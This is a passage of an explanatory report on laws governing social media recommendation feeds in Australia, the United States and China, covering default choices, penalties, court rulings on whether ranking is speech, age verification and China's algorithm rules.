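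Under the draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can use any information associated with a user's account to select material and display it to that user. A list of followed accounts is such information, so the definition, read literally, covers even a chronological feed of posts from those accounts. The rules will need a narrower definition if they are meant to distinguish a service's predictions from a user's own choices.

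Finally, the choice has to last. At the launch of the draft, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a "genuine and enduring choice", according to an Australian Government transcript. Wells said users could change their minds as often as they liked. GeekRadar suggests testing this by choosing the following feed on Friday and checking whether the app still opens on it on Saturday. The European apps at issue in the Amsterdam case failed that test.

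At the launch, one journalist asked what would stop platforms from making Australians opt out repeatedly, and another mentioned European users who lost functions such as messaging when they switched. Wells replied that the Australian notification would ask people directly which feed they wanted as their primary one. That would help people find the option, but it would not stop a platform from making the option unpleasant to use. The minister's power appears broad enough to require equal functions in both feeds, and the draft also allowed the Commissioner to order a platform to take specific steps. Whether the rules will require equal functions is still undecided.

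Even if well enforced, the choice would be coarse. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) objected that an all-or-nothing approach leaves little room for people who want a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, called an off switch a sensible start and looked ahead to services where universities, news organisations and communities could offer their own feeds. In *Duty of choice*, First Principles Policy (2026) similarly saw users' lack of control over how feeds select content as the main problem.

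The following feed also depends on how many accounts a person follows and how they found them. A new user may have almost nothing to read, while someone who has used the app for ten years may follow hundreds of accounts that the recommendation system suggested. In experiments on X, such accounts stayed in people's feeds after the algorithm was turned off.

### Opt-out, opt-in or a neutral prompt

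The Australian debate was largely about which feed people should get if they don't choose one. They get the personalised feed under an opt-out rule, as in the EU, and posts from the accounts they follow under an opt-in rule. A neutral prompt is meant to make a default unnecessary by getting every user to choose.

The economist Sinclair Davidson opposed the bill, arguing that platforms already offer the choice, since his own X feed has both a "For you" and a "Following" tab. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the United States embassy, also an opponent, objected to mandates for "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems", arguing that such rules impose one rigid design on every platform.

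The Greens and Teach Us Consent wanted an opt-in model, which Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* describes as requiring platforms to get explicit consent before showing people algorithmic content. Under this model, personalisation is something done to users that requires their permission, whereas Davidson treats it as an ordinary product feature that they can opt out of.

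Asked why she had not chosen opt-in, Wells called the government's version "optimal through the middle" and a neutral choice. Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media* notes that the government avoided calling it either opt-in or opt-out. Wells expected many people to keep the algorithm because it entertains them or helps them support local businesses, and said the government respected that choice. By her standard, the measure could succeed even if most people kept the algorithm.

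Research on pension enrolment suggests that requiring people to choose can produce a very different result from offering an option they have to seek out. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied an American company that had required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Early enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when the company enrolled only those who signed up.

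That effect may not be as large on social media. Many employees want to save but keep putting off the paperwork, so a deadline helps them do what they already intended. Feed users have less to put off, because they can change the feed with one tap and see the result at once. The employer also had no strong reason to obstruct either choice, whereas a platform that earns money from viewing time has a strong reason to obstruct a choice that would reduce it.

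In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 25 prefer followed accounts, 45 prefer recommendations and 30 don't care enough to do anything. Under opt-out, only 5 of the 25 find and use the setting. Under opt-in, 40 of the 45 turn recommendations on. With a neutral prompt, everyone with a preference chooses the feed they prefer, and the other 30 split evenly if they can't skip the prompt.

| Design | Users on followed accounts | Users on recommendations |
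|---|---|---|
| Personalised unless refused | 5 | 95 |
| Prompt; closing it keeps recommendations | 25 | 75 |
| Prompt; users must answer | 40 | 60 |
| Prompt; closing it gives followed accounts | 55 | 45 |
| Unpersonalised unless requested | 60 | 40 |

The three prompts have the same wording, but their results range from 25 to 55. The difference of 30 is the number of indifferent users. The treatment of people who close the notification would hardly matter if only 6 in 100 were indifferent, but it would matter more than anything else in the rules if 60 were. The word "notification" is ambiguous here, since people often ignore notifications. If people can swipe the prompt away and recommendations stay on, the rule is an opt-out rule that is better publicised.

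Opt-in is also weaker than it looks in the table, because platforms want people to turn recommendations on and would keep inviting them to do so and make it easy. Under opt-out, platforms have an incentive to discourage people from switching. People would probably switch away from an unpersonalised default faster than from a personalised one, unless the rules limited how often a platform could ask again.

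A compulsory prompt will very likely lead more people to turn off personalised feeds than the European opt-out has. The case for going further and making personalised feeds opt-in is narrower, and depends mostly on what should happen to people without a firm preference and whether they are better off with fewer recommendations.

### Mosseri's 50 percent

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks users are worse off without algorithmic recommendations. While the government was consulting on the draft, he told an Australian press briefing that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent when people switch recommendations off, and that their satisfaction drops sharply. He also warned that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* reports his remarks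 and disputes his conclusion.

Engagement should fall after the switch, because a ranking built to maximise predicted engagement should produce more engagement than one that ignores it. In the earlier football example, switching to the chronological feed cut total predicted engagement by about 25 percent. That figure does not show whether the user preferred three football posts to a mixture of football, news and a friend's photo.

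"As much as 50 percent" is also an upper limit. It could be the result for one measure, one country or one type of user, and the average could be much smaller. If Instagram assigned people to the two feeds at random, the difference would be the effect of the feed. If it compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with those who had not, part of the difference might exist because people trying to spend less time on Instagram would be more likely to switch and would use it less anyway.

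The figure is good evidence of what platforms could lose. If half the users in a country switched and each engaged half as much, total engagement would fall by a quarter, and advertising income might fall with it. Experiments on shopping and streaming services have measured similar commercial losses. Such losses help explain why companies resist these rules, but they do not necessarily mean that users are worse off.

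The Next Web replies that legislators regard heavy engagement and long hours as the harm, so what Mosseri described is the law working. It adds that he gave no figures for wellbeing or regret, and that Meta has elsewhere presented extra time on Instagram as a success. But this reply gives too little weight to satisfaction. People who enjoy a feed less have lost something, even if they also waste less time on it. Weighing that loss would require knowing how far satisfaction fell, whom Instagram asked, and whether the fall lasted once people had adjusted the accounts they follow.

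The point about companies is harder to dismiss. If a user follows 40 friends who each post once a week and 10 companies that each post three times a day, the friends produce about 6 posts a day and the companies 30. Companies then fill about 84 percent of a purely chronological feed. The Next Web concedes that this is a problem but blames Instagram, arguing that its ranked feed led professional accounts to post so often.

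The problem has remedies that don't require profiling users. Instagram could show at most one post per account per day, which would cut the companies' share to about 64 percent, or it could let users see friends first. In a feed limited to followed accounts, users can also remove a company's posts by unfollowing it. Mosseri's objection is therefore a good argument against requiring strict chronological order, but a weaker one against the choice Australia has announced, which does not clearly require that order.

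How much people change their behaviour after switching feeds is weak evidence of how many others would want to switch. A 50 percent drop therefore does not support The Next Web's suggestion that the modest take-up of Europe's feeds without profiling is more likely due to the option being hidden than to lack of interest.

### Censorship and the missing risks to democracy

Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his side wins the 2028 election. In *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, the Liberal Party complained that the bill had weak safeguards for free speech and journalism and gave the minister too much power. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that large fines for vaguely defined harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. A cautious company would remove anything that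 might break the rules, because it risks a fine for leaving a post up but rarely for taking one down.

Albanese answered that the law gives control to people, not to the government. Wells "emphatically" ruled out its use against misinformation or political commentary. She said that for adults the duty covers only material that is already illegal, and that the law otherwise offers them a choice.

Wells's description was narrower than the September draft. The draft's list of seriously harmful material covered child abuse, threats, terrorism and extreme violence, but also anything that encourages illicit drug use. The minister could add any material that she was satisfied might cause serious harm, even if it was legal. Wells pointed out that the Senate can reject such additions, but in her own example the minister would have acted in early January and the Senate could not have voted until it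 returned in February.

The objection is much weaker against My Feed, My Way itself. A choice between recommendations and followed accounts does not require anyone to classify a post as harmful. It removes no content and treats all political views alike, although accounts that rely on recommendations to reach strangers would lose some of their audience. People can support the feed choice and oppose the ministerial power over harmful material, or vice versa. The Act combines the two, so repealing it would end both. The duty is due to start in late 2027, so platforms may have little time under it before voters decide.

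Other critics worried about what the law omits. A commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that, for adults, the duty covers only the harmful material and conduct on a legislated list, and that recommender systems fall outside it. The draft list did not include election interference or damage to public debate. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse. An Australian feed that amplified divisive political posts to adults would not breach the duty unless the posts fell into a listed category.

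A separate provision of the draft might narrow that gap by requiring written assessments of "all reasonably foreseeable risks" of harm, not only those relevant to the duty, and effective measures in response. A regulator could try to read democratic harm into that phrase, but that would be hard to argue after Wells's assurance about political speech. The government's answer to one group of critics explains much of the other group's complaint, because a duty to protect public debate would require somebody to decide what damages it.

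### What a breach could cost

Under the draft, a platform that failed to provide a required user empowerment tool would breach its duty of care. A platform that ignored the feed rules would so face the same maximum penalty as one that neglected child safety, although a court would set the actual amount.

The government originally proposed a fixed maximum fine of A$109.2 million, the figure in Albanese and Wells's September statement. The draft set the maximum at 60,000 penalty units, the standard units for fines in Australian law. At A$364 a unit, the value given in Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, that is A$21.84 million, and the maximum for a company is five times as much. The Greens' deal added a maximum of 5 percent of global revenue. Wells defended the percentage by saying it fell between Canada's 3 percent and the EU's 6 percent.

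GeekRadar reports that the higher of the two amounts applies:

$$\text{maximum penalty} = \max(\text{A\$109.2 million},\ 0.05 \times \text{worldwide turnover})$$

The fixed maximum of A$109.2 million equals 5 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of A$2.184 billion. A company with a turnover of A$1 billion faces the fixed maximum, which is almost 11 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of A$4 billion, the maximum is 5 percent of turnover, or A$200 million.

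The amendment matters most for the largest platforms. A company with a turnover of A$100 billion earns A$109.2 million in under ten hours, so the original maximum penalty might have cost it less than complying. Five percent of that turnover is A$5 billion, or about 18 days' revenue. If Mosseri is right about engagement, a platform could still save money by making the following feed unattractive, as long as the rules allowed it.

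## The United States: bans on personalised feeds for minors

New York and California have passed laws that keep personalised feeds from minors, in most cases unless a parent agrees. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, contrasts the newest of these laws, which gives under-16s in California no choice, with the EU's optional feed and Australia's planned prompt.

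The American laws face a legal objection with no close parallel in Europe or Australia. If ranking posts is a form of speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how a state can regulate it.

### A federal switch that Congress never passed

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, an earlier federal proposal, was much milder and covered adults too. Senator John Thune, a Republican, first introduced it in 2019. It divided ranking systems by the data they use. An "opaque algorithm" uses data that a person did not expressly supply for ranking, such as their browsing history or the platform's guesses about their interests. An "input-transparent algorithm" uses only what the person supplied for that purpose, such as search terms or a list of followed accounts.

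Large platforms could have kept their opaque algorithms as long as they told users about them and provided an easy switch to an input-transparent version. The personalised feed would have stayed on until the user turned it off, as under the EU's Article 38.

Digital Policy Alert's *Introduction of Filter Bubble Transparency Act into the US House of Representatives* records that Thune reintroduced the bill in June 2021 and that a House version followed in November. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2023 without passing. The Kids Off Social Media Act, which senators from both parties introduced in January 2025, would go further by barring platforms from using personalised recommendation systems on users under 17.

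### What the states count as an addictive feed

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both of 2024, define an "addictive feed" in similar terms. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) quotes California's definition, which covers any service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of user-generated media for someone based on information that they provided or that is otherwise associated with them or their device. The definition does not require proof that a particular feed is habit-forming.

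SB 976 makes several exceptions. A platform may answer a search if it does not link the search terms to the user. It may show media that the user "expressly and unambiguously" requested, including everything from a particular creator. It may offer the next item in a creator's existing series if the item does not play automatically. The law also exempts private messages, accessibility settings and signals that a user is a minor. New York's statute has similar exceptions for searches, followed accounts and private messages.

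Under these rules, Instagram could show a fifteen-year-old every post from the clubs and friends he follows, but it could not use his viewing history to pick the posts he would probably like best. This is because the exception for followed accounts stops applying once the platform also uses other information about him. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the main appeal ruling on SB 976, the court accepted that some feeds would be close cases but found the criteria clear enough.

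SB 976's definition is stricter than Thune's in one respect. If the boy had ticked "football" in a list of interests when he signed up, an input-transparent algorithm could have used that answer. SB 976 restricts ranking by information the user provided, with an exception for requests for specific media or creators, and a general interest in football probably doesn't qualify.

The laws do not require a chronological feed, either. AM 920 The Answer's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape* reported in 2025 that without parental consent, young people's feeds would be limited to posts from accounts they follow. But the Californian definition does not cover a list of the most popular videos that is the same for every user, because such a list uses no information about them. TikTok could offer minors something close to the popularity feed it built for Europe.

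New York's law applies only to services that offer such feeds as a significant part of what they provide. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), the state's rules set the threshold at 20 percent of user traffic interactions. If someone spends 100 minutes watching ten long videos from channels they subscribe to and ten minutes flicking through 40 recommended clips, the clips make up 80 percent of the videos but only 9 percent of the time. A service used this way could fall above or below the threshold, depending on whether use is measured in videos or minutes.

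### Consent, start dates and penalties

New York published its final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Platforms will then need verifiable parental consent before showing anyone under 18 an addictive feed or sending them notifications at night. The statute bars platforms from degrading the service for minors whose parents refuse, which addresses a complaint European users have made about the alternative feeds there. The Attorney General can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

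SB 976 also lets parents consent for anyone under 18. Even with consent, platforms must let parents limit their child's time on addictive feeds and make a non-personalised feed the default. The time limit is one hour a day unless parents change it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces the law. For now, it applies only where a platform actually knows that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must apply it to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult.

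California's second law, AB 1709, takes effect on the same day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16, and parents cannot waive it. Rijo (2026), in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*, reports fines of up to $50,000 for each affected child.

| | New York, SAFE for Kids Act | California, SB 976 | California, AB 1709 |
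|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Can a parent allow the personalised feed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age check | Users who say they are adults | All users, from 2027 | Needed before offering the features to anyone |
| Start | 25 January 2027 | Enforceable now for known minors | 1 January 2027 |

From January, a fifteen-year-old in Los Angeles will have no lawful way to get a personalised feed, a sixteen-year-old will need a parent's permission, and an adult will have to pass an age check.

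The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* describes an earlier version of the bill, which followed Australia in barring under-16s from having accounts. Legislators later changed it to allow accounts without the addictive features. The digital rights group EFF said the amended bill was still a ban on social media for under-16s. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) describes the enacted rule as narrower than a complete ban.

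The law's practical effect will depend on how platforms respond. They must delete under-16 accounts and the associated personal information unless they offer those users a version without the restricted features. Facebook could use its existing feed of followed accounts. TikTok told the court that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. A company that finds a second version too expensive can comply by excluding under-16s, in which case the law would effectively ban them from that platform.

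### What the Supreme Court left open

The platforms argue that selecting and ordering posts is expression, so restricting how they do it restricts speech, and that the states cannot justify the restriction. They compare themselves to newspapers. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing what to publish is the editor's job.

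The court applied that principle to social media in *Moody v NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they apply their content standards to their main feeds, because decisions such as removing hate speech reflect a judgement about which messages are acceptable.

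In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt in a separate opinion, asking what should happen if an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

Much of the litigation since then has been about what this footnote covers. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint against SB 976 that the footnote does not cover its feeds. It said that because it applies its values and policies throughout Facebook, Instagram and Threads, the finished feeds are edited compilations and have full protection. California reads the footnote as describing the part of the process that SB 976 regulates.

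### The Ninth Circuit on SB 976

NetChoice challenged SB 976 before it took effect. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, left the feed restrictions in place but blocked the limits on notifications and a requirement to publish figures about minors. NetChoice appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which suspended the whole law while it considered the case. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the three-judge panel's opinion, issued in September 2025.

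The panel did not decide whether personalised feeds are speech, but it described a spectrum. Algorithms that promote a platform's own message or carry out detailed editorial instructions from people are probably protected, while one that only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want "probably is not expressive". A court has to know how a feed's algorithm works to place it on that spectrum, and NetChoice could not supply those details on its members' behalf. Nelson concluded that the companies would have to take part in the case themselves.

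NetChoice had also asked the court to strike down the feed restrictions for everyone. To win that, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones across every service it covers. The court named ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb among the sites that might be affected and noted that NetChoice had not explained how their recommendations work. It conceded that meeting this standard may be unrealistic under current doctrine. In practice, the ruling makes it hard to strike down a broad law in a single case, so challenges have to proceed one platform at a time.

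The panel did strike down one provision, which hid like counts from minors by default. Because a like count is a statement with particular content, the court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means available. The provision failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. A rule making minors' accounts private by default survived because it does not depend on what anyone says and so faced only intermediate scrutiny.

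NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider the panel's decision. It objected that the panel had narrowed *Moody* without giving other courts a workable test. The objection has some merit, since the opinion identifies the two ends of the spectrum and most commercial feeds fall between them.

### Davila's mirror

Meta, TikTok and Google each sued in November 2025 with evidence about their own feeds, an option the panel had left open. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025), the companies called SB 976 a content-based restriction on speech. The Attorney General's office replied that the law "is about protecting speech" and that companies had shown they were willing to use addictive design.

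On 5 August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block the feed restrictions. He asked the companies what message a personalised feed conveys, and they gave similar answers. TikTok said its feed tells users that the content is consistent with TikTok's values and that they will probably find it informative or entertaining. In his view, the companies leave the choice of what is interesting to a model that predicts what will keep a particular person engaged, and the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests.

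His example was TikTok showing someone a series of cat videos, which does not mean that anyone in its management has decided cats are good. A rule against hate speech is different because people wrote it, and it expresses a moral judgement that applies to every user. SB 976 does not restrict such rules, so a platform can still remove or demote whatever it finds objectionable.

The companies replied that people are involved throughout, choosing what the system should maximise and monitoring the results. Davila answered that a decision to maximise engagement is not itself a message. The companies also said that moderation and personalisation are too closely connected to separate. He found that they could be separated, because platforms first filter out material that breaks their rules and then rank the rest by predictions about the user.

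That separation is the most vulnerable part of the ruling because ranking, though distinct from filtering, also involves choices. In X's formula, someone decides how much a reply counts compared with a like and how far a report should push a post down. Two platforms with identical data about the football fan could give him different feeds because their staff value different things. An appeal court might consider those choices editorial judgement.

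The judge's reasoning is stronger when applied to the message the companies described, "We think you will find this interesting." That message would fit any feed, even one made up entirely of football, and it stays the same when every post changes. A newspaper's front page normally conveys more. But the reasoning has a problem, because it gives the most protection to the platforms that steer their users most. For example, a company that pushed its owner's political opinions at teenagers would have a stronger free speech claim than one that showed football to football fans.

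Davila also rejected the companies' argument that minors have a right to receive information and cannot find much of it by searching through billions of videos. He replied that SB 976 removes no content, so minors can still search for it, and that platforms can recommend media in response to something the user has deliberately done. This answer works well for minors who know what they want to watch, but less well for those who don't know that a subject or community exists, since recommendations are most useful to people who could not have named what they were looking for.

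The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the restrictions in the meantime. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that he refused later in August, finding the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause them irreparable harm. All these rulings are preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

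### If ranking turns out to be speech

Even if the states lose this argument, their laws could survive. The Ninth Circuit held that SB 976 as a whole does not depend on the content of posts, because it treats a feed of football clips and a feed of political speeches alike. The feed restrictions would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny, like the private accounts rule, and the state would have to show that they serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the fate of the like-count rule suggests that the restrictions would be unlikely to survive.

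Twenty-four states, including New York and Texas, and the District of Columbia supported California before the Ninth Circuit. The states included some of the most conservative and most liberal in the country. NetChoice considers New York's law unconstitutional too, and said in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that the state "doesn't need to replace parents".

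That complaint fits AB 1709 better than the law NetChoice was discussing. New York's law and SB 976 both leave the final decision to a parent, and the Ninth Circuit pointed out that Californian families who do not share the state's worries could opt out. AB 1709 gives parents no such choice, so a parent who thinks a fifteen-year-old benefits from the chemistry lessons YouTube recommends cannot turn the recommendations back on.

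Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits against AB 1709 on 4 November 2026. Google particularly emphasises parental choice in its suit. Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, quotes Meta's charge that the law makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". That charge would better fit a law dictating what a feed must contain than AB 1709, which restricts the data and lets Meta choose a substitute.

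The new suits add an argument that does not depend on whether ranking is speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. Meta argues that arranging posts is part of publishing them, and that a state therefore cannot penalise a company for how it arranges them. California can answer that it penalises the use of a child's data, whatever the posts contain. If Meta is right, the federal law overrides California's ban even if the First Amendment allows the ban.

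### Checking everyone's age

To treat minors differently, a platform has to check the ages of all its users, including adults. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) lists some of the methods New York will accept for users who say they are over 17, including official identity documents, an image or video, and cross-checks of an email address and phone number. The state does not prescribe a technology, and ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that the rules set out how to judge whether a method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy.

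EFF objects that AB 1709 threatens the privacy and free speech of all Californians, not only young people. Someone who posts anonymously about an abusive employer or an illness may not want to give a platform their passport or a face scan to prove their age. NetChoice argued before the Ninth Circuit that age checks deter adults from using the services.

Less intrusive methods reduce this problem but make more mistakes. Suppose 10,000 users say they are adults and 500 of them are really minors. An age-estimation tool that is right 95 percent of the time for both groups would flag 475 of the minors and miss 25. It would also wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 adults. Half of the people it flagged would therefore be adults, who would have to show a document or accept the feed meant for minors. A stricter setting would catch more of the minors but also flag more adults.

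Davila had found in the first case that some tools can estimate age without any action by the user. Users would then not need to show a passport, but such a tool may rely on their behaviour, so a platform might have to analyse what people watch to decide whether it can use that information to personalise their feeds. SB 976 restricts the data a platform can use to rank content but does not stop it from collecting that data.

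The courts have not yet decided whether the age checks are lawful. The Ninth Circuit found the challenge premature because California had not written its rules, and added that users who feel burdened by the checks would have to bring their own case. In *Free Speech Coalition v Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. But states may keep that material from minors, whereas most of what a personalised feed contains is lawful for a fifteen-year-old to see.

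The burden on adults also depends on what they lose by refusing an age check. Under SB 976, an adult who refuses can still post, search and follow people but gets the feed meant for minors, which is a much smaller loss than exclusion from the service. AB 1709 appears to be harsher. As quoted in Meta's complaint, it bars a platform from offering the restricted features "to any user of any age" until the platform has an age verification system. Meta has not challenged that clause.

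### Does the ranking itself harm minors?

Justifying these laws requires evidence that personalised ranking is worse for young people than another feed would be. Most of the evidence California cited is about social media as a whole. Its legislature found that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one platform and that more than a third say they do so almost constantly. It also relied on a US Surgeon General's report that linked social media to depression, self-harm and poorer sleep.

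Even with a chronological feed, a teenager can lose sleep over messages from friends or feel worse after comparing herself with classmates. New York et al.'s *Amicus Brief*, which supports SB 976, also cites research that does not isolate the effects of personalised feeds. In *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media* (2022), Amy Orben and colleagues found ages at which heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. The study measured how much young people used social media, but not how platforms ranked their feeds.

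Evidence about recommendations in particular comes from test accounts. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, describes one such result in Henry, *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?*. A new account that looks like a teenage boy's receives toxic-masculinity content within about half an hour, without anyone searching for it. Because the account has no history, the system recommends what similar users watch.

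This finding supports the laws more directly, because ranking by age and sex produced the exposure. It does not measure what happens to boys who see such videos. A test account also does not get bored or scroll past videos as a person would. A ban might not keep the videos away, because any that were popular enough would also appear in a feed of the most-watched clips.

The evidence that personalisation lengthens use is stronger. Adam Mosseri's figure for lost engagement on Instagram suggests that it does, and adults in experiments spent less time on chronological feeds. But teenagers may respond differently. They may have fewer accounts to follow or more friends who post, and some could move to another app instead of using their phones less. Spending less time on a feed is also a benefit only if that time was doing harm, so cutting an hour of use matters more if it was replacing sleep than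 if it was filling a bus ride.

A court might not require this kind of proof. When the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule on private accounts for minors, it accepted that limiting interaction with strangers "logically serves" minors' mental health by reducing screen time. If it applies the same reasoning to personalised feeds, the laws could survive on evidence that researchers would find insufficient.

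### The Meta settlement

Meta has agreed to other limits for teenagers. In August 2026 it settled claims by US states that its products harm children. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) puts the payments at $18 billion. Meta would owe the same amount under AB 1709 if it were fined the maximum for 360,000 affected children.

The changes Henry lists include time caps, limits on notifications during school, overnight blocks, no autoplay, hidden like counts and a ban on plastic surgery filters. Many of these are default settings that can be switched off. None of them changes how Meta chooses posts for minors. Rizoiu complains that they limit exposure but leave "the engine underneath" working to maximise engagement.

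Meta now presents its own teen limits, including a two-hour cap, as better than AB 1709. Rijo points out that many of these limits come from the settlement Meta had just reached with California. The two approaches help different people. The cap takes two hours away from a teenager who would otherwise scroll for four, but one who watches videos about extreme dieting for 45 minutes a day never reaches it and keeps seeing the same recommendations. If a court applied strict scrutiny, Meta could cite the cap as a less restrictive way to reduce compulsive use, but not as a substitute for a rule about what the system recommends.

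The settlement will also make the new laws harder to evaluate. A drop in use among Californians under 16 in early 2027 could come from the feed ban, the autoplay ban or Meta's time limits. Comparing fifteen-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds would not isolate the effect of the feed ban either, because AB 1709's autoplay ban has the same age limit. New York offers a better test, since its law does not restrict autoplay. Researchers could compare its teenagers, before and after 25 January, with those in a neighbouring state that has no such law but where the settlement applies equally. They would have to allow for the limits on night-time notifications and include teenagers whose parents agreed to the personalised feed, because those families may differ from the rest. They would also need Meta's data, and Lewis Mitchell, a data scientist at Adelaide University, expects the company's restrictions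 on researchers to make independent measurement difficult.

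## China: an off switch and a duty to break up repetitive feeds

Chinese users gained a right to turn off personalised recommendations in March 2022, more than a year before large platforms began to offer such an option in the EU. The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and encourage them to make feeds less repetitive. China is therefore an obvious test of the R Street Institute's warning that regulating feeds invites government control over the flow of information.

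### What binds and what only encourages

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules jointly with three other authorities. The rules cover trending lists, search filters, generated content and software that assigns jobs to workers, as well as personalised feeds, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation published at Stanford University.

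Article 17 requires platforms to offer either an option that does not target users' individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the platform must stop using it immediately. Platforms must also let users choose or delete the tags used to personalise their recommendations, which Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not require.

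Deleting tags gives users finer control than an off switch. The football fan from the earlier example could delete "football" and keep the rest of his personalised feed. But this may not achieve much if the ranking model relies mainly on his viewing history, since it could infer the same interest from the matches he has watched.

The "or" in Article 17 also leaves a gap, because a platform that chose to offer the off switch could remove its recommendations and put nothing in their place, as YouTube does on its home page in Europe.

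Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicate content and scatter similar items, which is the re-ranking step described earlier. (DigiChina translates the first measure as "de-weighting", but "deduplication", used in China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, is closer to the Chinese.) The article's stated aims are to avoid harmful effects on users and to reduce disputes, and it does not mention diversity.

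| Article | What platforms should do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" | Binding; penalties under other laws |
| 8 | Avoid models that lead users to addiction or overspending | Binding; fines possible |
| 11 | Display content that fits mainstream values on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups | Binding; penalties under other laws |
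| 12 | Remove duplicates and spread similar items apart | Encouraged; no penalty |
| 14 | Not manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion | Binding; fines possible |
| 16 | Tell users about recommendation and publish its basic principles | Binding; fines possible |
| 17 | Provide the off switch and control over tags | Binding; fines possible |

If a violation can be fined and no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first warn the platform and order it to correct the problem. If the platform refuses or the case is serious, they suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. A large platform could easily pay the fine, but it could not operate for long without new posts.

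### The campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024 the four authorities began a campaign against "information cocoons", the Chinese term for something close to filter bubbles. It also covered manipulated trending lists, the treatment of gig workers and prices that vary with a customer's profile. Companies had until 31 December to examine and correct themselves, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024). The authorities were to verify the results in January and finish an in-depth assessment by 14 February 2025.

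Cai, writing for the law firm Guantao, explains the campaign's checklist to companies in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Platforms may not force people to pick interest tags, and they must show users their tags. Pressing "not interested" must make similar items appear less often. When a user turns recommendations off, the platform must not impair normal use of the service or keep asking the user, through pop-ups for example, to turn them back on.

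Those last conditions close the gap in Article 17 and address problems that European users have complained about and Australia has yet to settle. YouTube would find it hard to defend its blank home page under them. The checklist is weakest on where platforms must put the switch, because it requires only that the switch be convenient.

The checklist went further than Article 12 on repetition. It told platforms to vary their feeds more through deduplication and scattering, to record how well this worked and to cooperate with inspectors. Cai advises companies to keep full documentation and to explain their methods in official filings, for instance with flowcharts or pseudocode. The regulation itself had not changed, but platforms can no longer treat reducing repetition as optional, because they have to show inspectors what they have done about it.

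As Cai describes it, the checklist has no minimum level of variety. A Chinese platform could therefore set λ, the weight in the re-ranking formula, so that the feed hardly changed. In practice the inspector decides whether the result is good enough.

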